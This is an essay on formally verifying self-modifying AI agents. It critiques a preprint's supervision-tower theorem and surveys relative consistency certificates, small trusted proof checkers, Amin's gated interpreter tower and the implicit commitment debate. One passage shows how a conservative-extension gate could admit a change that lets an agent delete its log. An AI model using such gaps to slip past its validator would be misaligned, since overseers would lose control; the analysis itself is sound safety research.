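The preprint then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to have P will still have it in its next version. This is the question a validator faces. The inference fails for the preprint's own example, where P is the property of answering every input. The rule in that example produces a program that treats input 0 as the old one did and answers no other input. The example satisfies all the hypotheses, but the next version never has P, so "it will lose P" is always the correct answer for a program known to have P. The undecidable question in this example is whether the original program had P.

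The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose P is the property of answering input 0, and the next version treats input 0 the way the old one treated input 1. Then knowing that the old program answers input 0 gives no general way to tell whether the new one will.

In the tower, M0 is the agent, M1 must certify that M0 has P, M2 has the same task for M1, and so on. The supervision theorem assumes that every supervisor can carry out any computation and modifies itself by a rule that meets the conditions above. The theorem has three parts. (a) For each supervisor, no algorithm decides whether it will go on supervising correctly after it modifies itself. The proof applies the persistence theorem to the supervisor. (b) Adding another level only repeats the difficulty, because (a) applies to the new supervisor as well. (c) No finite tower guarantees that M0 will keep P, because (a) also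 applies to the top supervisor, which has nothing above it.

A fixed validator doesn't meet the hypotheses. Its next version is always the same program, so the rule never makes any program lose P. The preprint argues that a supervisor must be able to represent whatever the system below it might do, and so must itself be a general system. Even if this is right, the supervisor need not rewrite itself, because a program that searches for proofs in V can reason about every other program while its own code stays the same. The preprint allows that a rule limited to a few permitted changes may not be disruptive, in which case the persistence theorem doesn't apply, but adds that such a system gives up some of its capacity to improve. A fixed validator gives up this capacity, but the agent can still change in every way that V proves acceptable. If V is sound and acceptable changes are those that preserve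 P, no change the validator approves will make the agent lose P.

The preprint makes a different argument against weaker supervisors. It models such a supervisor as observing a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, then constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't affect a validator that reads the program. If the only instruction that can produce output prints 0, a short proof establishes, without running the program, that it can't print anything else on any input.

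A problem is undecidable when no one algorithm answers all of its infinitely many instances correctly. Single instances can still be easy. The halting problem is undecidable, but it is easy to prove that a program which prints 1 and stops will halt. Part (a) treats the future of one particular supervisor as undecidable, which the persistence theorem doesn't support. The theorem does imply that for any sound V there are programs and rules about which V proves neither answer, but designers can try to avoid such programs by writing the supervisor so that a proof about it is available. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) agrees with earlier work that exact evaluation is possible for restricted architectures with inputs of fixed length. The preprint replies that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware, and that even a single finite system may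 take an infeasible amount of computation to check. The amount of computation is a real practical limit, but the lack of a general algorithm doesn't matter to designers who need a certificate only for the machine they have built.

Part (a) also seems to apply the persistence theorem to the wrong property. Its conclusion is about whether a supervisor's verdicts remain correct, but its proof uses the set of programs whose status with respect to P stays the same, where P is the safety property the supervisor is supposed to check in the system below. Suppose P is the property of answering every request without ever deleting the log, and a supervisor's modifications affect only how it handles its own log. Its rule can then be disruptive for P while every verdict stays the same. Whether the verdicts remain correct is trivially decidable in this case, because any that were correct before are still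 correct.

The proof could be repaired by also assuming that the rule is disruptive for correct supervision. The theorem would then cover rules already known to turn at least one correct supervisor into an incorrect one. It would still not cover a validator that never changes, and it would still concern all programs at once. The only claim left in part (c) is that the top of any finite tower has no supervisor above it, and this doesn't depend on Rice's theorem.

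### The regress of verifiers

The preprint presents its supervision theorem as a formal version of a "verifier regress" that it attributes to a 2017 journal article. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016), an earlier version of that article, describes an infinite regress of verifiers. Trust in a proof depends on trust in whoever or whatever checked it, and that checker needs checking in turn. The chain typically ends with a single human being, whose inner workings nobody can verify with current technology.

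Yampolskiy says mathematicians already knew this idea informally. He quotes Calude and colleagues, who observed that one eventually runs out of agents to check the proof, and that all of them could have made a mistake. He also quotes Fetzer, who wrote in 1988 about a regress of relative verifications for computer programs. A verifier that checks itself doesn't end the regress, because an error could make it report that it is correct.

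From this Yampolskiy concludes that AI is unverifiable, because an AI can serve as a verifier and verifiers can't be verified. He means that verification never gives complete certainty. In that sense, a ten-line program and every mathematical theorem are unverifiable too. He accepts that more checking makes an error less likely, and that people can have as much assurance as they are willing to devote resources to. He had earlier proposed that each generation of a self-improving system should ideally produce a proof of its safety for outsiders to examine, which is close to what a validator requires.

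His regress also differs from the one that comes from Löb's theorem because it concerns mistakes in checking, which independent checks reduce. If each of three checkers has a one-in-a-hundred chance of missing a certain error, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a million. Extra checkers don't help if V has a false axiom, because they can all correctly confirm that a proof follows the rules of V, and the change it approves may still be unacceptable. A stronger theory doesn't help catch mistakes in the checking. Designers who want to rely on a validator therefore need reasons to think that its program runs as intended, and separate reasons to think that its axioms are true.

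## The case for certifying the change instead of the whole system

A validator that cannot prove its replacement sound can still prove that the replacement will approve only what the validator itself can prove. Anyone who relied on the old validator then loses nothing by switching. The same standard could apply to every change an agent makes to itself. People already rely on the current version for their own reasons, so the validator needs to show only that the change makes nothing worse. Supporters of this approach also want to keep the part of the system that everyone must trust as small as possible.

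### Relative certificates

A relative certificate for a change from T to T′ is a proof that if the old theory is consistent, so is the new one, written Con(T) → Con(T′). The best-known example is Gödel's 1938 proof that if the set theory ZF is consistent, so is ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, which was controversial in the early twentieth century, any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each.

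Gödel defined a collection L of sets in stages, where each stage adds only the sets that some formula can define from the previous stages. ZF proves that every axiom of ZFC holds if "every set" and "some set" mean "every set in L" and "some set in L". If someone found a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, a program could convert it as follows.

1. Rewrite each line so that it speaks only about sets in L.
2. Wherever the proof uses an axiom of ZFC, insert the ZF-proof that this axiom holds in L.

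The result is a ZF-proof of a contradiction. So if ZF is consistent, ZFC is too.

*Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) describes consistency proofs as transformations of proofs in one theory into proofs in another. Gödel's transformation only rearranges finite strings of symbols, so even a theory as weak as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) can prove that it works. PRA has no axioms about infinite sets and covers little more than the functions a program can compute using loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start.

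The validator can therefore be much weaker than the agent. One that reasons in PRA can certify the move from ZF to ZFC, although it can't prove that either theory is consistent. Its certificates also combine, since Con(T0) → Con(T1) and Con(T1) → Con(T2) together give Con(T0) → Con(T2). A line of agents can keep changing this way forever, whereas agents that certify their successors by reflection have to give each successor a weaker theory.

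The gate must compare each new version with the current one. If it compared every proposed axiom with the original ZFC, an agent could adopt both the continuum hypothesis and its negation and become inconsistent.

By Löb's theorem, PRA cannot prove that all the certificates it proves are true. PA can, because PA proves reflection for PRA. Designers who reason in PA can therefore prove that if the first version is consistent, so is every version the gate will ever install. PA is enough for this guarantee even if the agents reason in ZF. If the validator certified soundness instead, a guarantee about every future version would require a theory stronger than V, which is already stronger than the agent's.

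### Changes that raise consistency strength

Some changes have no relative certificate. The earlier argument that T+1 has higher consistency strength than T applies to any T′ that contains T and proves Con(T). If T proved Con(T) → Con(T′), then T′ would prove it too and could infer Con(T′), which is impossible if T′ is consistent. So neither T nor any other theory contained in T′ can certify a change to a consistent T′ of this kind. Hamkins (2022) notes in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* that set theorists routinely rank theories with an argument like this. Once they have shown that one theory proves the consistency of another, the incompleteness theorem implies that the first, if consistent, is stronger, so they don't have to show directly that an implication is unprovable. By the definition of consistency strength, a weak base theory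 can supply a relative certificate exactly when the consistency strength of T′ is at most that of T.

An agent looking for stronger axioms will soon want a change that has no relative certificate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* presents large cardinal axioms as the canonical way to move up the hierarchy of ever stronger systems. One of the simplest is that an inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC with this axiom proves that ZFC is consistent, so if the enlarged theory is consistent, neither ZFC nor anything weaker can certify the addition.

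A stronger validator can still prove the implication Con(T) → Con(T′). ZFC, for example, proves Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on outright, so it also proves every implication among them. Hamkins says that using ZFC as the base theory trivializes this tower of theories. But a proof of Con(T) → Con(T′) that works by proving Con(T′) never uses the assumption Con(T). Although its conclusion is a conditional, the proof certifies the consistency of T′ outright, and anyone who relies on it is relying on ZFC.

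A change can lack a relative certificate even if it leaves the agent's theorems the same. Con(T) refers to T through a description of its axioms, and Hamkins cites Solomon Feferman's discovery that different descriptions of one theory can have consistency statements of very different strength. For example, suppose a program lists the axioms of PA while it searches for a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program lists only the axioms of PA. But proving the listed theory consistent requires proving that ZFC is consistent, so a weak validator cannot certify an agent's switch from a plain listing of PA to this one.

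Relative certificates also preserve only consistency, not truth. PA with ¬Con(PA) added is consistent if PA is, so a gate that checked only relative consistency would admit it even though the added axiom is false.

### Conservative extensions

Logicians have a stricter condition that does preserve truth. T′ is a conservative extension of T if it contains T and proves no new sentences in the language of T, so any new theorem has to use new vocabulary. If everything T proves is true, then everything T′ proves in T's language is also true, because the theorems are the same.

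For example, Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZF with classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. GB proves nothing about sets that ZF does not prove. *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025) credits Joseph Shoenfield with the first purely proof-theoretic demonstration of this, and points out that Con(ZF) → Con(GB) is already provable in a weak arithmetic with very little induction but with an axiom that towers of exponentials always have a value. The proof uses this axiom because a ZF-proof can be that much longer than a GB-proof of the same theorem. Moving from ZF to GB can therefore be worthwhile for an agent. It gains no new theorems about sets, but some of the old ones now have proofs short enough to find.

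A theory can also be conservative over another for only some claims. Gödel's proof about the axiom of choice shows that ZFC is conservative over ZF for arithmetic. The natural numbers in L are the ordinary ones, so the conversion turns a ZFC-proof of an arithmetic sentence into a ZF-proof of the same sentence. An agent that uses set theory only to prove claims about programs could therefore adopt the axiom of choice without changing which of those claims it can prove.

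A gate that admits only conservative extensions rejects PA with ¬Con(PA), and it also rejects PA+1. It even rejects the true axiom that Goodstein's routine halts on every input, because PA can express that statement but can't prove it.

### Gentzen's proof as a weak validator with one strong principle

To certify a theory outright, a validator must use at least one principle that the theory can't prove, but it doesn't have to prove everything the theory proves. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof for PA needs only PRA, which lacks most of PA's induction, and one principle that PA can't prove.

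Gentzen's principle is about the ordinals below ε0, the smallest ordinal above all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) represents these ordinals as finite nested lists. The empty list is an ordinal, and so is any finite list of ordinals in which no member is larger than the one before it. In this notation, () is 0, (()) is 1, ((), ()) is 2, ((())) is ω and (((), ())) is ω². The larger of two lists is the one with the larger member at the first place where they differ. If one list runs out before they differ, it is the smaller. We can then state the principle as the claim that no primitive recursive function, the kind of function PRA deals with, produces an endless decreasing sequence of these lists.

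Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, objects that what Gentzen did is much more subtle than the usual summary, which is that induction up to ε0 suffices to prove PA consistent. Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε0 to every PA-proof and gave a procedure that turns any PA-proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. For example, if the proof uses induction to reach a claim about the number 5, the procedure replaces that induction with the five steps from 0. The proof may get longer while its ordinal gets smaller, much as the terms of a Goodstein sequence can grow while their ordinals fall. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals. Induction up to ε0 rules out such sequences, so PA is consistent.

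PRA can carry out all of this except the principle itself. PA contains PRA, so if PA proved the principle, it would also prove Con(PA), which it cannot do if it is consistent. As with Goodstein's routine, PA has a separate proof for each tower but no single proof for them all. This is because each taller tower requires induction on a formula with more quantifiers, and no single formula of arithmetic can stand for all these formulas (*Unprovability in Mathematics*, 2021). According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), the principle captures everything in PA that goes beyond finitist reasoning, the cautious style of reasoning about finite objects that PRA represents.

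Chow uses Gentzen's theory to show that, contrary to a common belief, a consistency proof need not assume everything it certifies. Gentzen's theory does not contain PA, because it lacks induction for complicated formulas, and PA does not contain it either. It proves Con(PA), so it has higher consistency strength than PA and is no exception to the limits on what theories can prove. But the extra strength comes from one principle, which people can examine separately.

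A validator that does without the agent's axioms can only certify successors on simpler claims. Con(PA) amounts to reflection for roughly the Π1 claims. That is enough to approve a successor that reasons in PA if an acceptable action is one that never leads to some checkable event, such as the deletion of a log, but not if acceptability is a more complicated claim. Any theory that proves all of RFN(PA) contains PA, because if PA proves a sentence A, the theory can verify that proof by calculation and then infer A by reflection.

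### A small trusted checker

The validator is also a program, and its users have to trust that it checks certificates correctly. In 1972 Robin Milner described LCF, a system for producing proofs by machine. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) traces a now common design back to LCF. In this design, a large program searches for proofs by any method, and a small checker, the kernel, examines the result. Nobody has to trust the search program, because a bug in it can waste time but can't make a correct kernel accept a bad proof.

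If a kernel checks everything that matters, most changes to the rest of the system need no certificate. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own workflow, tools and proof-producing code to prove more theorems in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. A program that the agent can't modify rechecks every finished proof with a trusted copy of Lean. A bad rewrite can therefore make the agent prove fewer theorems, but it can't get an unproved theorem counted as solved.

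Changes to the checker itself do need a proof, but the proof can cover just the change. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker that runs inside the core of an operating system. It checks proofs from an automated solver called cvc5, which gains new rewrite rules over time, so the checker has to gain them too. Keel keeps its rules in a table, and its soundness proof uses only the fact that each entry is sound. To add a rule, a developer therefore has to prove only that the rule is sound. In one extension of the table, the proof about the C code needed only two one-line edits. Almost all the proofs depend on the table, so the computer still had to recheck nearly everything, which took 4.7 minutes.

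### Amin's gated tower

Amin applies this discipline to programs that can change the language they run in. A reflective language lets a program inspect and modify its own interpreter, the program that executes it. Computer scientists built several such languages from the 1980s onwards but found them very hard to reason about. In 1998, Mitchell Wand showed that in one setting, two expressions are safe to interchange only if they are identical except for their variable names. Amin thinks reflection became unmanageable because nobody could check the modifications, and that proof checkers have now made checking them practical.

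Amin's pattern has a substrate, a proposer and a gate. The substrate is the system that changes. The proposer, which may be a person, a search procedure or a language model, submits each modification with the evidence the gate requires. The gate, ideally small and mechanical, accepts or rejects the modification by a fixed criterion called its policy. Some gates might require only a successful run in a sandbox, but in Amin's main example the evidence is a proof accepted by Lean's kernel.

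The substrate in this example is a tower of interpreters modelled on Black, a reflective language from the 1990s. Level 0 is the user's program, and each higher level holds the interpreter for the level below it. A component called base-apply determines what happens when the user's program applies an operator to arguments. The operator comes first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) initially has no value because it has a number in the operator's place.

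The proposed change makes base-apply treat a number in the operator position as an instruction to multiply by it. Then (2 3 4) gives 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The policy is that each change must be a conservative extension. In *lean-emerald*, companion code that Amin published under the user name namin, this means that the new base-apply must give the same result as the original for every call on which the original succeeds. The multiplication change satisfies this because it does something new only when the operator is a number and passes every other call to the original code.

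Another proposed change would double every numerical result. When *lean-emerald* runs with a gate that accepts everything, installing both this change and the multiplication change gives 48 for (2 3 4) and 6 for (+ 1 2). The original answer to (+ 1 2) was 3, so the doubling change cannot be proved to be a conservative extension, and the gate that requires proofs rejects it. That gate accepts only changes on an approved list, each with its Lean proof. If the list is empty, the gate rejects the multiplication change too, so a rejection does not show that a change is bad.

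Amin's condition is weaker than the one logicians use for theories. Adding Con(PA) to PA keeps all the old theorems but settles a question that PA left open, so logicians do not count it as conservative. The multiplication change likewise keeps all the old results and gives a value to an old expression that had none, but the policy permits it. This difference could matter for safety. Suppose an agent's interpreter fails whenever a program tells it to delete the log. A change that made the command work would be a conservative extension in Amin's sense, because the old interpreter returned no result for that command. The policy preserves the agent's existing abilities but not the limits that people may have relied on. Designers who want to preserve those limits need a different policy, which the pattern allows them to choose.

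The policies can also change. The policy for changes to level 0's interpreter is part of level 1, and a program can replace it only through the gate between levels 1 and 2, which has its own policy at level 2. *lean-grey*, another of namin's programs, contains a proof about a tower of this kind. A policy is sound if it admits only conservative changes, whatever rule is currently in force. The theorem assumes that every policy in the tower, and every policy a program could install, is sound. Under that assumption, no program can break conservative extension at any level or bring in an unsound policy, however many levels up it reaches. The code also includes a counterexample without the assumption, in which a policy that accepts every change lets a program overwrite basic operations with 0.

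No gate in the tower establishes the assumption. A level can verify changes to the level below but not to itself. *lean-grey* leaves open whether one could prove a counterpart of Gödel's theorem stating that no program in the tower can verify the soundness of all its policies. If the tower has a top, someone has to choose the policy there without a gate above to check it. In *lean-grey* the levels go up without end, so the designers have to assume that every level starts with a sound policy. They also have to trust the Lean kernel, because the guarantee depends on the proofs it has accepted.

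A policy of conservative extension would never let an agent's logic become stronger. The related project *climber* has a gate for changes that make it stronger. It starts from T0, a small system of propositional logic with a symbol for "T0 proves", and admits a new axiom scheme if Lean accepts a proof that every instance is true. One such scheme, "if T0 proves φ, then φ", lets the system derive Con(T0), which T0 alone does not derive. This is not yet a case of Gödel's theorem, because T0 has no rules for its provability symbol. Lean's own logic proves that T0 is sound, so the certificate isn't relative. The gate therefore relies on a stronger theory again, and anyone who accepts its approvals has to accept that theory's axioms.

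## The case that accepting a theory already commits one to trusting it

A validator that reasons in T+1 has all the agent's axioms plus the sentences of RFN(T). By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove all of these sentences. On one influential view, they still need no outside justification, because anyone who accepts T is already committed to its soundness, and adding RFN(T) only makes that commitment explicit.

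The view goes back to Solomon Feferman. In a 1962 paper he studied sequences of theories in which each theory adds reflection for the ones before it, an idea he took from Turing. Feferman (1991), in *Reflecting on incompleteness*, describes the later theories as ones "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory", and says that reflection principles generate them. He asked how much mathematics a person commits to by accepting the natural numbers, and his answer was predicative mathematics, which roughly means defining each set only in terms of things already defined.

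Walter Dean gave the view its usual name, the implicit commitment thesis, in a 2015 paper that argues against it. In his formulation, accepting the axioms of a theory S commits a person to statements in the language of S that the axioms don't prove.

The most natural argument for the thesis uses truth. If the axioms of T are true and every rule of proof leads from truths to truths, then by induction on the length of proofs, all the theorems are true. This argument can't be carried out in T, because no formula of T defines truth for T's own language, but a person who accepts T and understands "true" apparently can give it. Brauer (2022) defends the thesis in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* but doesn't want to rest it on this argument. Philosophers disagree about which axioms for truth are correct, and under some popular ones the induction fails. Where it succeeds, reflection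 is an ordinary theorem of T plus a theory of truth, so the commitment is explicit, and the question is why anyone should accept the theory of truth.

### A proof from two principles

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai found an argument that doesn't mention truth. In *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, they write I(T) for the implicit commitments of T. They don't define I(T), but they assume that it satisfies two principles:

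- Invariance: suppose a fast program turns every proof in T′ into a proof of the same sentence in T, and a weak base theory proves that the program always works. Then every commitment of T′ is also a commitment of T.
- Axiom reflection (they call it simply "reflection"): suppose the base theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then "for every x, φ(x)" is a commitment of T.

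The proof also uses a known fact called the small reflection principle. For any particular numbers n and k, T proves the sentence

if n codes a T-proof of φ(k), then φ(k).

T can prove the conditional "if n codes a T-proof of φ(k), then φ(k)" because it can settle by calculation whether n codes such a proof. If n does not, T refutes the "if" part, which is enough to prove the conditional. If n does, then φ(k) is a theorem of T, and the conditional follows again. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns the claim that φ(k) holds if some number codes a proof of it, because the small principle deals with only one candidate proof at a time.

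The argument for RFN(T) now runs as follows.

1. Choose a formula φ, and let T′ be T with the conditional above added as an axiom for every n and every k.
2. T already proves each of the new axioms, and a fast program can write out the proofs. By invariance, every commitment of T′ is a commitment of T.
3. The base theory proves that all the conditionals are axioms of T′, since T′ lists them. By axiom reflection, the sentence "for every n and k, if n codes a T-proof of φ(k), then φ(k)" is a commitment of T′.
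4. By step 2, the same sentence is a commitment of T.

This sentence is another way of writing the instance of RFN(T) for φ. Since φ could be any formula, the commitments of T include all of RFN(T). The two principles don't require more than this, because both hold if I(T) contains exactly the theorems of T+1.

Anyone who accepts PA is committed to the claim that Goodstein's routine halts on every input, which PA+1 proves but PA can't.

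Neither principle has this effect alone. Invariance holds if a theory's only commitments are its own theorems. Łełyk and Nicolai also show that axiom reflection alone adds no new theorems to a theory like PA, whose infinitely many axioms come from a schema, a single pattern with a blank for any formula. Only axiom reflection takes us from separate instances to a general claim, but invariance lets us apply it to theorems by first listing them as axioms. Together they come close to the ω-rule. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, a set of slides surveying the debate, Halbach (2026) credits Feferman with the result that over PA, uniform reflection for S is equivalent to the scheme "if S proves φ(x) for every x, then φ(x) for every x".

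Someone who doubts RFN(T) can therefore ask whether axiom reflection is as plausible for T′ as it was for T. A person who accepts every instance of PA's induction schema has one general reason for doing so, which also supports general claims. Each new axiom of T′, by contrast, has its own justification by calculation, and if n does code a proof of φ(k), the justification is that T proves φ(k). Accepting all of them for a single general reason seems to require trusting T's proofs in general. The theorem is still useful to a supporter of the thesis, because it shows that anyone who accepts two modest-looking principles must also accept uniform reflection. It is less likely to persuade someone who didn't already trust T's proofs in general.

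The original theorem covered only theories in the language of arithmetic. Łełyk and Nicolai extend it to set theory by letting commitments carry over from one theory to another when the first can be translated into the second so that its theorems become theorems and the natural numbers stay unchanged. Without the condition on the natural numbers, PA would inherit a contradiction. Feferman showed that PA with ¬Con(PA) added can be translated into PA, and the commitments of this extended theory contradict each other. Łełyk and Nicolai's theorem gives uniform reflection for formulas whose variable x ranges over natural numbers. This is enough for an agent that reasons in set theory, provided that we can number its possible actions.

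### Finitism and Isaacson's thesis

Dean objects that some people have good reasons to accept a theory and no reason to go beyond it. As Colclough (2024) reports in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, Dean calls a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements its axioms don't prove. One stable theory strong enough for Gödel's theorems to apply would be a counterexample to the thesis, and Dean offers two.

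His first is finitism, the restriction of mathematics to reasoning about finite objects, as William Tait analysed it in 1981. For Tait's finitist, a number is a finite sequence, and the basic operation is to extend a sequence by one step. Tait argues that the functions we can construct in this way are exactly the primitive recursive ones, and that a finitist can prove exactly the theorems of PRA.

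Reflection would commit this finitist to much more than finitism allows. The argument is simplest for elementary arithmetic (EA), a theory weaker than PRA. For any formula φ, let ψ(n) be the sentence "if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) always implies φ(x+1), then φ(n) holds". EA proves ψ(n) for each particular n, by starting from φ(0) and applying the implication n times. EA can also prove that such a proof exists for every n. With RFN(EA), we can therefore infer that ψ(n) holds for every n, which is induction for φ. Since φ was arbitrary, EA with its own uniform reflection contains all of PA.

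The same argument applies to PRA, so a finitist who accepted RFN(PRA) would have to accept PA's full induction schema. In *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, Nicolai and Piazza (2019) point out that a small part of that schema is enough to define the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. Anyone who accepted the schema would therefore no longer be a finitist in Tait's sense.

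Dean's other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA is complete for purely arithmetical truth. On his account, the theorems of PA are the truths we can see to be true just by understanding the structure of the natural numbers. Other truths expressible in arithmetic depend on concepts that don't appear in their wording. We need infinite ordinals to see that Goodstein's sequences always reach 0. To see that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true, we need to understand that it is about proofs in PA and believe that PA is consistent. Colclough notes that a follower of Isaacson may well believe Con(PA), but will hold that the reasons for it come from something other than accepting PA.

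Dean also objects to the size of the commitment. Over PA, RFN(PA) is equivalent to induction up to ε0 for every formula of arithmetic, a more general form of the principle in Gentzen's consistency proof. It would be surprising if everyone who learned to reason by ordinary induction had thereby committed themselves to induction along such a long ordering. Brauer doesn't find this surprising, and thinks that people who disagree about it can appeal only to conflicting intuitions.

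Brauer has better replies to the two examples. We can't take in an infinite set of axioms directly, so accepting a theory means accepting it under some finite description. Tait's finitist can accept each axiom of PRA when it comes up, but has no general notion of a function, so can't formulate the claim that every definition by primitive recursion is legitimate. Tait says this himself. Tait's finitist therefore never accepts PRA as a whole, and a thesis about people who accept a whole theory under a description doesn't apply to the finitist.

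In replying to Isaacson, Brauer grants that a creature could understand the numbers well enough to reason in PA without having a general concept of proof. Such a creature would have no commitment to reflection, so the thesis is false if it covers every possible creature. It may still hold for anyone who has the concept of proof, which undergraduates routinely learn.

I find the first reply convincing, since it relies on Tait's own description of the finitist.

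The reply to Isaacson is less conclusive, because his claim was about what an understanding of the numbers justifies on its own, and Brauer agrees that this understanding alone doesn't justify reflection.

### Commitments that add no arithmetic

Nicolai and Piazza try to reconcile the thesis with Dean's examples. They divide the commitments of a theory into a fixed part, which everyone who accepts the theory takes on, and a variable part, which depends on each person's reasons for accepting it. The fixed part, which they call the semantic core, consists of principles about truth, such as the claim that all the theory's axioms are true.

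For theories with enough arithmetic, the semantic core is a conservative extension, so even a follower of Isaacson can accept it. For PA, the core includes the truth of the axioms but does not prove consistency. To prove consistency from the truth of the axioms, we would show by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem is true. This requires induction on a statement containing the word "true", and PA's induction schema covers only statements in the language of arithmetic. If we extend the schema to statements about truth, we can prove that every theorem of PA is true, and so that PA is consistent. Whether a person who accepts induction is committed to it for vocabulary added later belongs to the variable part.

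Colclough observes that Dean's notion of stability and version of the thesis nearly contradict each other by definition, so no argument is likely to reconcile them. Weaker versions of both are compatible. If stability rules out only new statements in the theory's own language, and the thesis allows commitments in any language, then principles about truth can satisfy both.

The compromise doesn't help a validator. To approve a successor that reasons in T, the validator has to prove an instance of reflection for T in the language the agent uses for its actions. A conservative extension of T proves such an instance only if T already does, and by Löb's theorem, T does so only when it already proves the statement that the instance is about. A validator therefore needs the stronger version of the thesis, which Dean's examples cast doubt on.

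### Certainty and entitlement

Even if accepting a theory commits us to its reflection principles, we may not be justified in believing them. Brauer argues that people who are mathematically certain of a theory's axioms, meaning that they have no mathematical grounds for doubting them, can be equally certain of its local reflection principles. Doubting "if T proves A, then A" would require a plausible scenario in which T proves A and A is false. There is no plausible scenario in which all the axioms hold and one of their consequences fails. If we are certain of the axioms, there is also none in which an axiom fails, so we have no mathematical grounds for doubting the principle.

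This argument gives a separate conclusion for each sentence A, but approving a successor with unboundedly many possible actions requires uniform reflection. Brauer stays neutral about uniform reflection, partly because the argument for it would need the extra assumption that the believer knows every number has a numeral. The argument also doesn't extend to theories that people believe with good reason but without certainty. If it did, nobody could have a justified belief in an inconsistent theory, which seems too strict a standard for justification.

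Leon Horsten's *On reflection* (2021) starts with a remark by Tyler Burge that our belief in the consistency of arithmetic is probably knowledge, although no proof adds much to our grounds for it. Horsten's explanation is that anyone doing mathematics in a theory presupposes that the theory is consistent. People engaged in such a project are entitled to rely on its presuppositions by default, without first collecting evidence, and this entitlement requires less than justification does.

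Halbach says he wouldn't accept this in a logic exam as a substitute for a soundness proof. Such proofs matter because logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating the rules of logic. But a soundness proof needs a theory of truth, and Halbach accepts that a theory may be stable in Dean's sense if one isn't committed to any notion of truth.

Entitlement to consistency would help a validator, because Con(T) is enough to approve successors when acceptability is a Π1 claim, though not when it is a more complicated one. Martin Fischer has argued directly for uniform reflection, from the idea that the natural numbers are what we get by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1.

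Cezary Cieśliński's approach uses believability in place of truth. A sentence is *believable*, roughly, if someone who accepts T has good reason to believe it. His theory includes a rule that if we can show that every φ(n) is believable, then "for every x, φ(x)" is believable too. With the small reflection principle, this rule makes each instance of RFN(T) believable, much as in Łełyk and Nicolai's proof. The rule again moves from all the instances to the general claim, so it gives no new reason to take that step to someone who was unwilling to take it before. *Reflecting on believability* examines this approach and distinguishes a stronger and a weaker sense of "commitment" in the literature.

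It is also unclear whether any argument from T to the soundness of T can give us a new reason to believe that T is sound. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, compares the question to one about perception. Liberals hold that seeing a red wall justifies the belief that it is red even if we have no prior reason to trust our eyes, while conservatives hold that we need such a reason first. A liberal about mathematics can start from the axioms, argue that they lead only to truths, and gain a justified belief in soundness. For a conservative, the axioms justify nothing until we have a reason to believe that T is sound, so the argument can't give us our first reason. According to Nicolai and Piazza, Jean-Yves Girard denies that reflecting on our acceptance of a theory has any value as evidence, because it depends on an earlier agreement about which axioms and rules to believe.

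### What the thesis saves the designers of a validator

The thesis is about people, so here it applies to the designers. The agent acts only on theorems of T, and any implicit commitments it might have are not theorems. Adding RFN(T) to the agent's axioms would only recreate the Löbian obstacle at T+1, so the designers give RFN(T) to a separate validator.

For Halbach, accepting a theory means using it rather than studying it from outside, so designers who let an agent act on whatever it proves in T clearly accept T in this sense. They also wrote the program that lists T's axioms and the checker that recognizes its proofs, so they have a description of T and the concept of proof. The replies that excuse Tait's finitist and Isaacson's arithmetician from a commitment to reflection therefore don't apply to the designers.

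Designers may not need the general thesis. Before they switch on the first version of the agent, they have to believe that any action T proves acceptable is acceptable, which is an instance of uniform reflection for T. A validator that reasons in T+1 relies on the same kind of assumption about later versions. The full scheme RFN(T) also covers all other formulas, but designers who trusted T's proofs about actions and doubted its other proofs would need a reason for the distinction. If the thesis is right, a validator at T+1 requires no trust beyond what the designers already placed in T, and the same reasoning applies to T+2.

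Accepting a theory does not commit designers to trusting every validator that reasons in a stronger one. Designers who accept only PA can repeat the step from T to T+1 many times. But if each round of repetition may go only as far as earlier rounds have justified, they never get beyond Feferman's predicative mathematics, even with a truth predicate. ZFC is much stronger than that, so designers who want a validator that reasons in ZFC need other reasons to believe its axioms.

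The thesis also applies to people who have accepted the wrong theory. Let T be PA with ¬Con(PA) added, which is consistent if PA is. Reflection for T implies that T, and therefore PA, is consistent. This contradicts the added axiom, so T+1 is inconsistent. A validator reasoning in T+1 can prove any change acceptable, whereas the agent reasoning in T at least can't prove everything. So designers who believe only that T is consistent can't adopt T+1 without assuming more.

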